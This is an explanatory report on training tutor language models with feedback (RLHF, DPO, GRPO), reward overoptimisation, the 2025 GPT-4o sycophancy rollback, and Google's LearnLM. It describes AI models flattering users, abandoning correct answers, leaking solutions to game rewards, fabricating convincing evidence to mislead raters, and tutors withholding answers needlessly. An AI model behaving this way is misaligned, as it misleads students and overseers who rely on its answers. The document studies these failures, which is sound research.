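# Reinforcement learning from feedback in educational language models, and whether the models learn from their mistakes

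## How feedback changes a language model

In reinforcement learning from feedback, a language model writes a reply, a person or program gives it a numerical score, and a training program adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Companies tuned their general chatbots this way, and researchers and firms now apply the method to tutor models, which are language models trained or instructed to teach. A tutor model usually starts as an ordinary chatbot. Ordinary chatbots tend to give students the answer, and developers use feedback largely to stop tutor models from doing the same.

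The number is called the reward, and whoever or whatever supplies it is the grader. A grader may be a user who clicks a thumbs-up, a teacher who compares two replies, an AI judge (a second language model with a marking scheme), a simulated student (a language model that plays the student), or an answer key. These graders measure different things. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply, and a match with the key shows that the final answer is right, but neither shows what a student will be able to do next week. When a developer reports that feedback improved a tutor model, it helps to know which measure went up and whether the model or its students became more accurate.

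### Weights, pretraining and worked examples

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The largest version of GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind much early work on feedback, has 175 billion of them. Given some text, the formula produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. The model's ability to handle fractions or French depends on its weights, which stay fixed in ordinary use and change when a developer trains the model.

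Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. The training program adjusts the model's weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. It also differs from teaching. If a student writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, a model that has only been pretrained may well continue with "the correct answer is 5/6", while a good tutor might ask whether 2/5 is more or less than a half.

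Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest remedy. People write good replies to a set of prompts, and the developer continues training the model on those replies exactly as in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage. The model learns by imitating the replies, so nothing in the data marks any reply as bad. The method also requires someone who can write the ideal reply. Judging which of two replies is better is often easier, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

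### Reply, score, update

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own replies. The model answers a prompt, and the grader scores the answer. The training program then calculates, for every weight, which small change would make that answer more probable. It moves the weights in that direction if the score was good and in the opposite direction if it was bad. The process then repeats with new replies from the slightly altered model. Specialists call the model's probabilities over replies its policy, which is why *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) and other textbooks call this kind of update a policy gradient.

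Suppose that, for the student with 2/5, the model states the answer 90% of the time and asks the question about a half 10% of the time, and that the grader rewards the question. After one update, the model might ask it 11% of the time. The question then appears slightly more often in the next round and earns more rewards, and after thousands of updates on similar prompts it may become the usual reply. Nobody has to write the question for the model, but the model must already ask it occasionally, because a reply that never appears can't be rewarded. Researchers disagree about how far such training adds abilities rather than bringing out existing ones, and their dispute centers on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

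### A reward model, and a penalty for drift

People are too slow and too expensive to score every reply in such a loop. The usual solution is a reward model, a model that developers train to predict a grader's preferences and then use to score replies in bulk. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine replies to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The reward model, r, assigns every reply a number, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two numbers into a predicted preference:

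P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two replies have the same reward, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A reply whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so a reward of 5 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

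The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings they had trained on 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. This is close to the rate of human agreement, but the models still mispredicted almost three judgements in ten. The contractors were paid to compare texts and were not the users who had asked the questions.

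With a reward model in hand, the developer looks for the model π that does best on this objective:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply from π, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the replies that π produces. It is zero when nothing has changed and grows as π produces more replies that were improbable under π₀. The number β scales the penalty, so a reply that has become ten times as probable is penalised by 2.3 × β.

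According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty has two purposes. It keeps the language model's replies similar to those the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for other replies. It also helps prevent the language model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. In the exact solution of the problem, each reply's new probability is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β), so a smaller β gives the rewards more influence. If two replies start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, the better one ends up with a probability of about 52% when β = 10 and 73% when β = 1. When β = 0.1, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1.

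Nobody can compute that solution directly for a real model, because there are far too many possible replies. Ouyang and colleagues approached it step by step with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update may change. The sequence of demonstrations, rankings, reward model and PPO became the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes four components, which are the policy, the reward model, the reference model and one that estimates how much reward to expect.

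### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without most of this. If the reward determines the best model, one can also work backwards from the model to the reward: r(y) equals β × log[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a constant that is the same for every reply to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, so the constant drops out. What remains is a quantity that a developer can minimise directly on a list of preferred and rejected replies, with no separate reward model. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO):

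loss = −log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

The preferred reply is w, the rejected one is l, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). At the start, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. Each update raises the probability of w and lowers that of l, with the largest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The usual version takes its pairs from a fixed list, so training doesn't use new replies from the model as it changes. DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning, though it has the same objective.

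For a tutor model, the hard part is getting the preference pairs. In *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*, Sonkar, Ni and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play a student who asked questions from biology textbooks. Two tutors replied: GPT-4 again, and a smaller model that had been through supervised fine-tuning. Each tutor also labelled its assessment of the student's answer, the action it chose (such as giving a hint or the solution) and the stage the problem had reached. Wherever the two sets of labels differed, the researchers took GPT-4's reply as preferred and the smaller model's as rejected. After DPO on pairs from 600 conversations, Llama 3.1 8B produced the correct labels 77% of the time, against 64% after supervised fine-tuning alone. Mistral 7B rose from 65% to 74%, and Zephyr 7B from 23% to 73%.

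Those are large gains, but "correctly" here means in agreement with conversations GPT-4 wrote. The researchers assumed GPT-4 was the better teacher whenever the forms differed. The accuracy scores involved no human students.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Whether a reward of 0.6 is good news depends on what one expected. PPO answers that with an extra network that estimates the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, proposed something cheaper: let the model answer the same question several times and use the average reward of that group as the expectation. This is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Every reply gets an advantage,

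advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

and the update makes the tokens of a reply more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also caps how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and keeps a KL penalty for drift.

The method carries over to teaching with little change. At ETH Zurich, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, ran eight complete dialogues between a tutor model and a simulated student for each mathematics problem. Each dialogue got one reward at its end, and the update touched only the tutor's turns. With four dialogues and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the arithmetic looks like this:

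| Rewards of the four dialogues | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the top row, the training program makes everything the tutor wrote in the two successful dialogues more likely and everything it wrote in the two failures less likely. This is crude, because a false statement by the tutor gets the same +1 as a good hint in the same dialogue if the simulated student still got the right answer.

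When all four dialogues fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model. (In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A failure affects the update only if another attempt at the same problem succeeds. Four successes are just as uninformative, as *F-GRPO* (2026) notes. Some training methods discard groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail, including DAPO, which *NGRPO* (2025) describes. Groups with a rare success do produce an update, but it is noisy because it depends on one or two attempts that happened to work. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) tries to fix this weakness. The choice of problems therefore matters a good deal. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues kept only those that the model playing the student solved unaided between 1% and 60% of the time.

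GRPO was developed to improve mathematical problem-solving. In *DeepSeekMath*, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. These scores measure how well the model answers questions, and a model that answers better does not necessarily teach better.

### Three meanings of "learning from a mistake"

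People say that a chatbot learns from its mistakes when they mean quite different things.

During training, failed attempts change the model's weights. A dialogue with an advantage of −1 becomes less likely, and the change affects every later user. But the reward includes no explanation of the error, so the program lowers the probability of the whole attempt without locating it.

Within a conversation, a model can revise its answer without any change to its weights. If a student objects that 1/2 + 1/3 cannot be 2/5, for example, the tutor model may apologise and give 5/6, because the objection is now part of the text from which it computes its reply. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) separates this step from training. The researchers gave a model its own first answer with written criticism, sampled several revisions, and picked the one that best took the criticism into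 account. On a test task, removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smaller versions at most 8.7%, so in 2022 only large models had any success even at using a correction on the spot. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the chosen revisions, which changes how it responds when the criticism is no longer in its input.

A correction may also affect later conversations, but only if the developer trains on it or the product stores a note and inserts it into later prompts. A stored note affects only the conversations that receive it. Without either mechanism, a student who corrects a tutor model on Monday may see the same error on Tuesday, and so may everyone else.

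### Three meanings of "improvement"

The claim that a tutor improved is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the reward went up, that the model's statements became more accurate, or that students learned more.

Ouyang and colleagues found that reward and accuracy can rise together, but do not always. Contractors preferred their models' replies after RLHF, and on tasks such as summarising a given text the models invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Their smallest model, with 1.3 billion weights, was an exception. Contractors preferred its replies to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger, so preference scores alone would not have revealed that it did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of its own size on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

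Preference scores and tests of the model's own knowledge don't measure student learning. The only way to find out whether students have learned is to have them complete a task without the tutor.

### Success with help and success without it

Learning is tested without the tutor because performance during practice can be a misleading measure of it. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as a relatively permanent change that supports later recall and use in new situations, and performance as what can be observed during practice or just after it. The paper reviews experiments in which the two differ. In one from 1969, people practised climbing a ladder. Those who got plenty of rest did better during training, but the group with little rest had caught up by a later test.

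AI help can create the same gap. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice. Students who used a plain chat interface scored 48% higher in practice than students who never had GPT-4, but 17% lower once the researchers took it away. A version with prompts designed to protect learning raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later loss.

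A newer set of randomised experiments on adults found an effect in the same direction, though it was smaller once the design improved. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, set participants fraction problems, gave half of them GPT-5 in a sidebar and removed it without warning for the last three problems. On those three problems, people who had had the AI answered correctly in 57% of attempts, compared with 74% for the others. But this experiment excluded anyone who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants could pass that filter with the AI's help. A second experiment excluded people based on an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 standard deviations (the difference between the averages divided by the spread among participants).

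In the AI group of that second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people with no AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not have caused the better result. The test also came minutes after practice, so it measured unaided performance and gave only a first indication of learning.

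### Proxies and overoptimisation

Every reward in this field is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what developers want, because they cannot wait a school term for exam results before each model update.

Training can push a proxy for the real goal so far that the proxy keeps rising while the goal itself stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and in tutoring its typical symptom is answer leakage, where the tutor gives the solution away. For example, a developer who wants students to be able to add fractions might reward the tutor model whenever the student's next answer is right. At first the hints get clearer, because clear hints lead to more right answers, and students probably learn more. Then the model starts to produce replies like "turn them into 3/6 and 2/6 and add", and later "it's 5/6, type that in". The reward keeps rising because the next answer is now right nearly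 every time, but the student is only copying it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Since they could not ask people for a fresh verdict at every stage of training, they let a large reward model stand in for human judgement (the "gold" standard) and trained smaller reward models on its choices. Then they optimised a language model against a small one and watched both scores. The gold score rose and then fell, and for reinforcement learning it followed a simple curve:

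gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. By this formula, a model that drifts about 2.7 times as far as the best point has lost everything it gained. More comparisons helped, while reward models that had seen fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than guessing. The KL penalty did less than its reputation suggests. In these experiments it worked like stopping early and brought no higher gold score for a given amount of drift, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

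In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that how far a developer can safely let a model drift from its starting point depends on the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a permitted drift, or divergence, of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. They proved this for a simplified model of the problem, then tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold standard and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the curve fitted closely. Allowing more drift than log M supports brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 40%.

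In both studies, the comparisons came from the same standard later used to judge the result, so the only possible problem was an imperfect copy of that standard. A tutor model has a further problem because the grader may be judging the wrong thing. If students click thumbs-up when the tutor gives them the answer, training on a million clicks will produce an excellent predictor of thumbs-ups, and the tutor that scores best on that predictor will give them the answer.

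## Rewarding what users approve of

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their replies, and the clicks are an easy-to-collect source of reward. In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, partly on such clicks. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too agreeable. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model flattering users or affirming what they believe at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy matters a lot in a tutor model because students often ask about things they have got wrong.

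### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI already used a mixture of rewards to train its models to give answers that were correct, safe, helpful and popular with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with newer data and changes to the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

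OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch this. The new version generally did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to check skills such as mathematics and coding, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. A good result was likely whether or not the replies had improved. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off. OpenAI released it anyway because users approved, and later called this the wrong decision.

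OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In a fuller account on May 2, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, and block a launch over bad behaviour even if users liked the model.

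OpenAI still saw some value in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment in which it removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem the ratings caused. Even long-term user satisfaction would not measure whether a tutor's students had learned.

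### From ratings to agreement

A slight preference for agreement among raters is enough to produce a very agreeable model. Suppose a student writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 and asks whether that is right. The starting model agrees in 20% of its replies and corrects the student in the other 80%. Raters compare one reply of each kind and choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. Some may share the misconception, while others know better but find agreement kinder.

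By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model then has to score agreement about 0.41 higher than correction. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drift. Agreement rises from 20% of replies to 27% with β = 1, and to 94% with β = 0.1.

The same arithmetic can work in the student's favour. If raters choose the correction 60% of the time, training with β = 0.1 cuts agreement to 0.4%. If the starting model agrees in only one of every thousand replies, training on the original ratings raises agreement to only about 5%, because there is so little agreement to reinforce.

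Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this. They also tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score. When the researchers sampled several ordinary replies to each of those prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased, and it increased further with more samples. On the remaining prompts, the same procedure made the replies more truthful.

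Preference scores usually favour the correction, but not on a large minority of questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that the bias is worse when the person asking the question also rates the answer, since people with a false belief tend to prefer replies that confirm it. If they are right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from students are about the worst case for this bias, and ratings from independent raters, such as the teachers Google employs for its tutor models, should be less biased.

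One possible remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues showed that, in theory, this can stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect these endorsements, and the model may learn to write ones that go undetected.

### Sycophancy before any ratings

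Approval ratings are only one source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion weights after each stage of training. On all three sycophancy tests, the models had reached at least 92% of their later score before any preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

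In one of those tests, which is close to tutoring, a user disputes the model's correct answer to a mathematical or medical question. The test measures how often the model abandons that answer. Preference training lowered the rate in two models and raised it by 3.3 points in the third. All three still abandoned correct answers in more than 40% of cases.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models, which had already been through preference training, wrote much of the text used for supervised fine-tuning, so the small models may have learned sycophancy from them. Their results also come from small models and may not hold for large ones. Still, a developer who leaves out thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't count on getting a candid tutor, because the example conversations may also teach agreement.

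### The misled-raters experiment

Raters can also approve of a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a model read a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or students, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge it, during which they could write tests and run the code. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts in both tasks.

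The models were small for the period, with 7 billion weights. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences and another with one built from people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. Participants then judged replies from before and after training without knowing which were which.

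| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved anywhere. In the first row it fell by 1.8 points, which *The Policy Cliff* (2025) also cites as a case of approval without progress. The raters spent at least as long checking answers after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read, and some incorrect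 ones passed every test the raters thought of. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model's errors misled people far less often.

### A dispute over the set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading task was nearly impossible during training. The program cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only score how plausible an argument sounded. When they repeated the training, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

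Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with general preferences, giving both models the full stories, using a newer language model and allowing room for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward went up. When they withheld the full stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell. They did not repeat the human ratings or rerun the other two versions. In the programming task, the program cut short about a third of the problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that task.

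Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real people often lack the time to check a long source, and that truncation is also common in practice. But their original paper had presented the set-up as standard, and the critics are right that readers could not have known about either restriction. The size of the effect on the reading task is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training.

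The experiment still applies to graders who can't check what they grade, including many students. Someone who asks a tutor to explain photosynthesis can judge whether the explanation is clear and friendly, but usually not whether it is true. The corrected experiment also suggests giving both the grader and the model the relevant material, because honest answers can then become the easiest way to earn reward.

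Other research supports this concern. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction score by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, it also increased unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback in principle rewards misleading people, and that training on users' own reactions has caused trouble in real products. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) notes that the best-known cases of chatbots urging vulnerable people towards serious harm arose on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This overlap is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't show that the training caused the chatbots' behaviour.

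### Tutors that accept wrong answers

In tutoring, sycophancy can be as simple as agreeing with a student's guess. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, with and without a student's suggestion such as "Is it C?". A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and a right one raised it by almost as much. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, was the most easily swayed. On one question, it gave the correct option a probability of 64% and a wrong option 21%, but when the student suggested the wrong option, that option's probability rose to 99%.

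Students who already know the answer therefore get better help than students who don't. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 switched to the student's suggestion less often, on 4% and 6% of questions. The models had to reply with a single letter, which left no room to reason, and all five are now old.

Newer models sometimes still give way when a student pushes back. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) wrote dialogues around 360 misconceptions in six subjects. The student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student then presses for agreement by using advanced jargon, citing class notes or asking not to be told they are wrong. In about 14% of these dialogues, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed the misconception or blurred the correction. GPT-5.2 failed most often when the student asked not to be told they were wrong (18%), and Claude when the student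 used jargon (18%).

Those figures depend on how one distinguishes tact from giving in to the user. GPT-5.2, one of two AI judges, marked none of its own replies as sycophantic. Kasneci and Kasneci settled the 530 cases in which the judges disagreed, ruling 520 of them sycophantic. They also overturned 10 of 98 verdicts on which both judges had agreed.

A student may also doubt work that is correct. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models correct solutions to 200 problems about trusses, the triangulated frames used in bridges and roofs. The student insisted that the solution was wrong, said that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with it, and asked what the mistake was. On problems that a model had solved correctly by itself, the rate at which it rejected the correct solution ranged from 1.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to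 50% for GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model.

Models that were good at solving the problems did not reliably confirm correct student solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed only 78% of the correct student solutions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% but confirmed only 70.5%. When a student's work contained an error and the student simply asked whether it was correct, every model found the error at least 90% of the time.

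Apostolakis and colleagues never asked a neutral question about correct work, so some of these rejections may come from a general tendency to find fault. A professor and an answer key are also evidence, so a cautious tutor might check the work again. But it should then still be able to say that the work is right, and the best models nearly always did.

None of these three studies compared a model before and after training on approval, so they show how common sycophancy is but not what caused it. They also didn't measure what students learned. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) notes that there is still little research on sycophancy in real conversations of several turns.

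### Feeling taught and being taught

Human teaching offers better evidence on whether learners can tell when they are learning. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared lectures with active instruction in introductory university physics. An experienced, highly rated instructor gave the lectures, while students in the active classes worked on problems in groups and got feedback. The researchers assigned students at random, and both groups received the same content and handouts. Each student took one class of each kind, so the result doesn't depend on comparing generous raters with harsh ones.

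Tests showed that students learned more in the active classes, but they felt that they had learned less. The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* describes interviews in which some of them told the researchers that active learning felt "disjointed" and that they worried nobody would correct their mistakes. Working on a problem gives students many more chances to notice what they don't understand than a smooth lecture does.

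In *Study shows students in 'active learning' classrooms* (2019), a news report on the physics experiment, a researcher said that "study after study" seems to find student evaluations completely uncorrelated with learning. This was a summary given in an interview, and the experiment can't confirm it because it compared two teaching methods, not many teachers.

Training a tutor model on student ratings would mostly waste effort if ratings had nothing to do with learning, but it would make the tutor worse if students reliably prefer the easier method that teaches them less. In that second case, training would favour polished explanations over questions that require work, even if every explanation were true. The physics result points to the second case, at least for the choice between explaining and making students think.

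### When approval is useful

A student's approval carries information that no answer key contains, because the student is the best judge of whether an explanation was confusing, too long or condescending. Tone can also affect learning. Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge research in which blunt correction made some learners less engaged or less persistent, and they don't count a reply as sycophantic merely because it is warm or cautious. A reply such as "you're close, but check the denominators" may deserve a higher rating than just "wrong".

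Approval is most reliable when the student's own belief isn't in question and the replies being compared are all correct. A developer could first discard replies that contain errors, confirm a misconception or give away the solution, and use ratings only to choose among the rest. The ratings would then reward clarity and kindness, not agreement with 2/5. A thumbs-down is also a useful prompt for someone to read the conversation and find out whether the student was lost or merely disliked being corrected.

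## Google's LearnLM: rewarding what teachers prefer

A teacher can judge whether a tutor's reply is true and whether it gives away too much, which a student usually can't. Google used teachers' judgement to build LearnLM, a family of tutor models based on its general-purpose Gemini models. It described the training in two technical reports in 2024 and then merged the work back into Gemini. It has since helped test LearnLM in British schools and Gemini's tutoring mode in Sierra Leone, so there is some evidence about students as well as ratings.

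### Turning teaching principles into conversations

Google's first version, LearnLM-Tutor, learned to teach only by imitation. In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) first set out to learn what a good tutor does. They held workshops with 60 learners, mostly university students, and 34 educators, mostly high-school science and mathematics teachers, and interviewed other teachers and academics. The advice included not giving away solutions too early, treating mistakes as chances to learn and noticing when a student is struggling. The researchers drew on this advice and research on learning to set five principles: encourage active learning, don't overload the student, help students reflect on their own thinking, stimulate curiosity, and adapt to each student's goals and needs.

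A model can't train on a principle, so the researchers needed conversations that put the principles into practice. They first paid human tutors and learners to chat by text, but the results were uneven and full of remarks about the session itself, and the final version left them out. It used three other kinds of teaching conversation:

- Language models played both tutor and student. When the simulated student made a deliberate mistake, the program told the tutor about it so that the tutor could respond to it.
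- The researchers turned school word problems into dialogues. Each tutor turn followed the next step of a solution written by a person, which made mathematical errors less likely.
- Teachers helped write a small number of "golden" conversations that showed all the behaviour the researchers wanted. These took a lot of work, and the researchers gave them extra weight in training.

The conversations with more human writing mainly taught the model tone and timing, such as when to pause or encourage, while the more synthetic ones taught it to find and correct mistakes.

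Teaching experts then compared LearnLM-Tutor with Gemini 1.0 using a publicly available tutoring prompt. In 189 pairs of conversations, they preferred LearnLM-Tutor on four of five criteria and had no preference on the fifth, accuracy. A separate check fully verified 93% of LearnLM-Tutor's factual replies and 96% of Gemini's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training changed how the model taught but did not make its statements more accurate.

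The researchers also found that a tutor can withhold answers too often. Users of earlier versions complained that unnecessary questions slowed them down and frustrated them, so Google steered later versions towards giving answers more readily.

### Scoring replies against an instruction

Jurenka and colleagues considered reinforcement learning the most promising next step, but they expected trouble collecting the preferences. Several replies may be equally good teaching, so raters will disagree. They were also unsure whether teachers, learners or both should do the rating, and how to combine their views. Raters also normally score one reply at a time, even though a lesson is made up of many replies.

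In *LearnLM* (2024), Google's LearnLM Team offered a way around the first problem. Schools and education companies had told Google that good tutoring depends on the age group, subject, culture and product. Google therefore stopped looking for a single definition of good tutoring and trained the model to follow whatever teaching instructions a school or developer puts in the system prompt.

This changed each stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning, every example conversation now began with its own instruction describing the teaching in that conversation. Vague instructions didn't help the model predict the tutor's replies, so it learned to ignore them. Raters saw conversations that also began with an instruction, and they labelled the model's replies by how closely they followed it. Google trained a reward model on these labels and used it to score replies during reinforcement learning.

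If the student writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 and the instruction is to ask one question at a time and never give the answer, asking whether 2/5 is more or less than a half should score well, and "it's 5/6" should score badly. If the instruction is instead to show a full worked solution and then set a similar problem, the question about a half becomes the worse reply. Because the reward depends on the instruction, Google could mix the teaching data into every stage of Gemini's ordinary training without teaching Gemini to withhold answers from everyone. Google also expected this mixing to keep the model from losing other skills, such as reasoning and factual accuracy.

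Google reports that reinforcement learning made the model significantly better at following teaching instructions than supervised fine-tuning did, but gives no figures for the comparison. It also doesn't disclose who the training raters were, how many labels they supplied or how much of the training mixture was teaching data. Teachers influenced the project from the start and experts judged the finished model, but the people whose labels determined the reward may not have been teachers.

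Another limitation is that the reward measures whether a reply follows the instruction, so a model can earn a high reward for following a bad one. For example, if a school tells the tutor never to explain anything, the tutor scores highest by withholding explanations.

### What the experts preferred

To test LearnLM, Google wrote 49 scenarios. In one, a student's Python program counts punctuation marks as letters, and the student wants a quick fix with little effort. People with advanced degrees and at least two years' tutoring experience played the students. Each acted out a scenario with LearnLM and with another model, in random order and without knowing which was which. Both models received the same teaching instructions. A separate group with similar qualifications then read the transcripts and made 10,192 assessments of 2,360 conversations.

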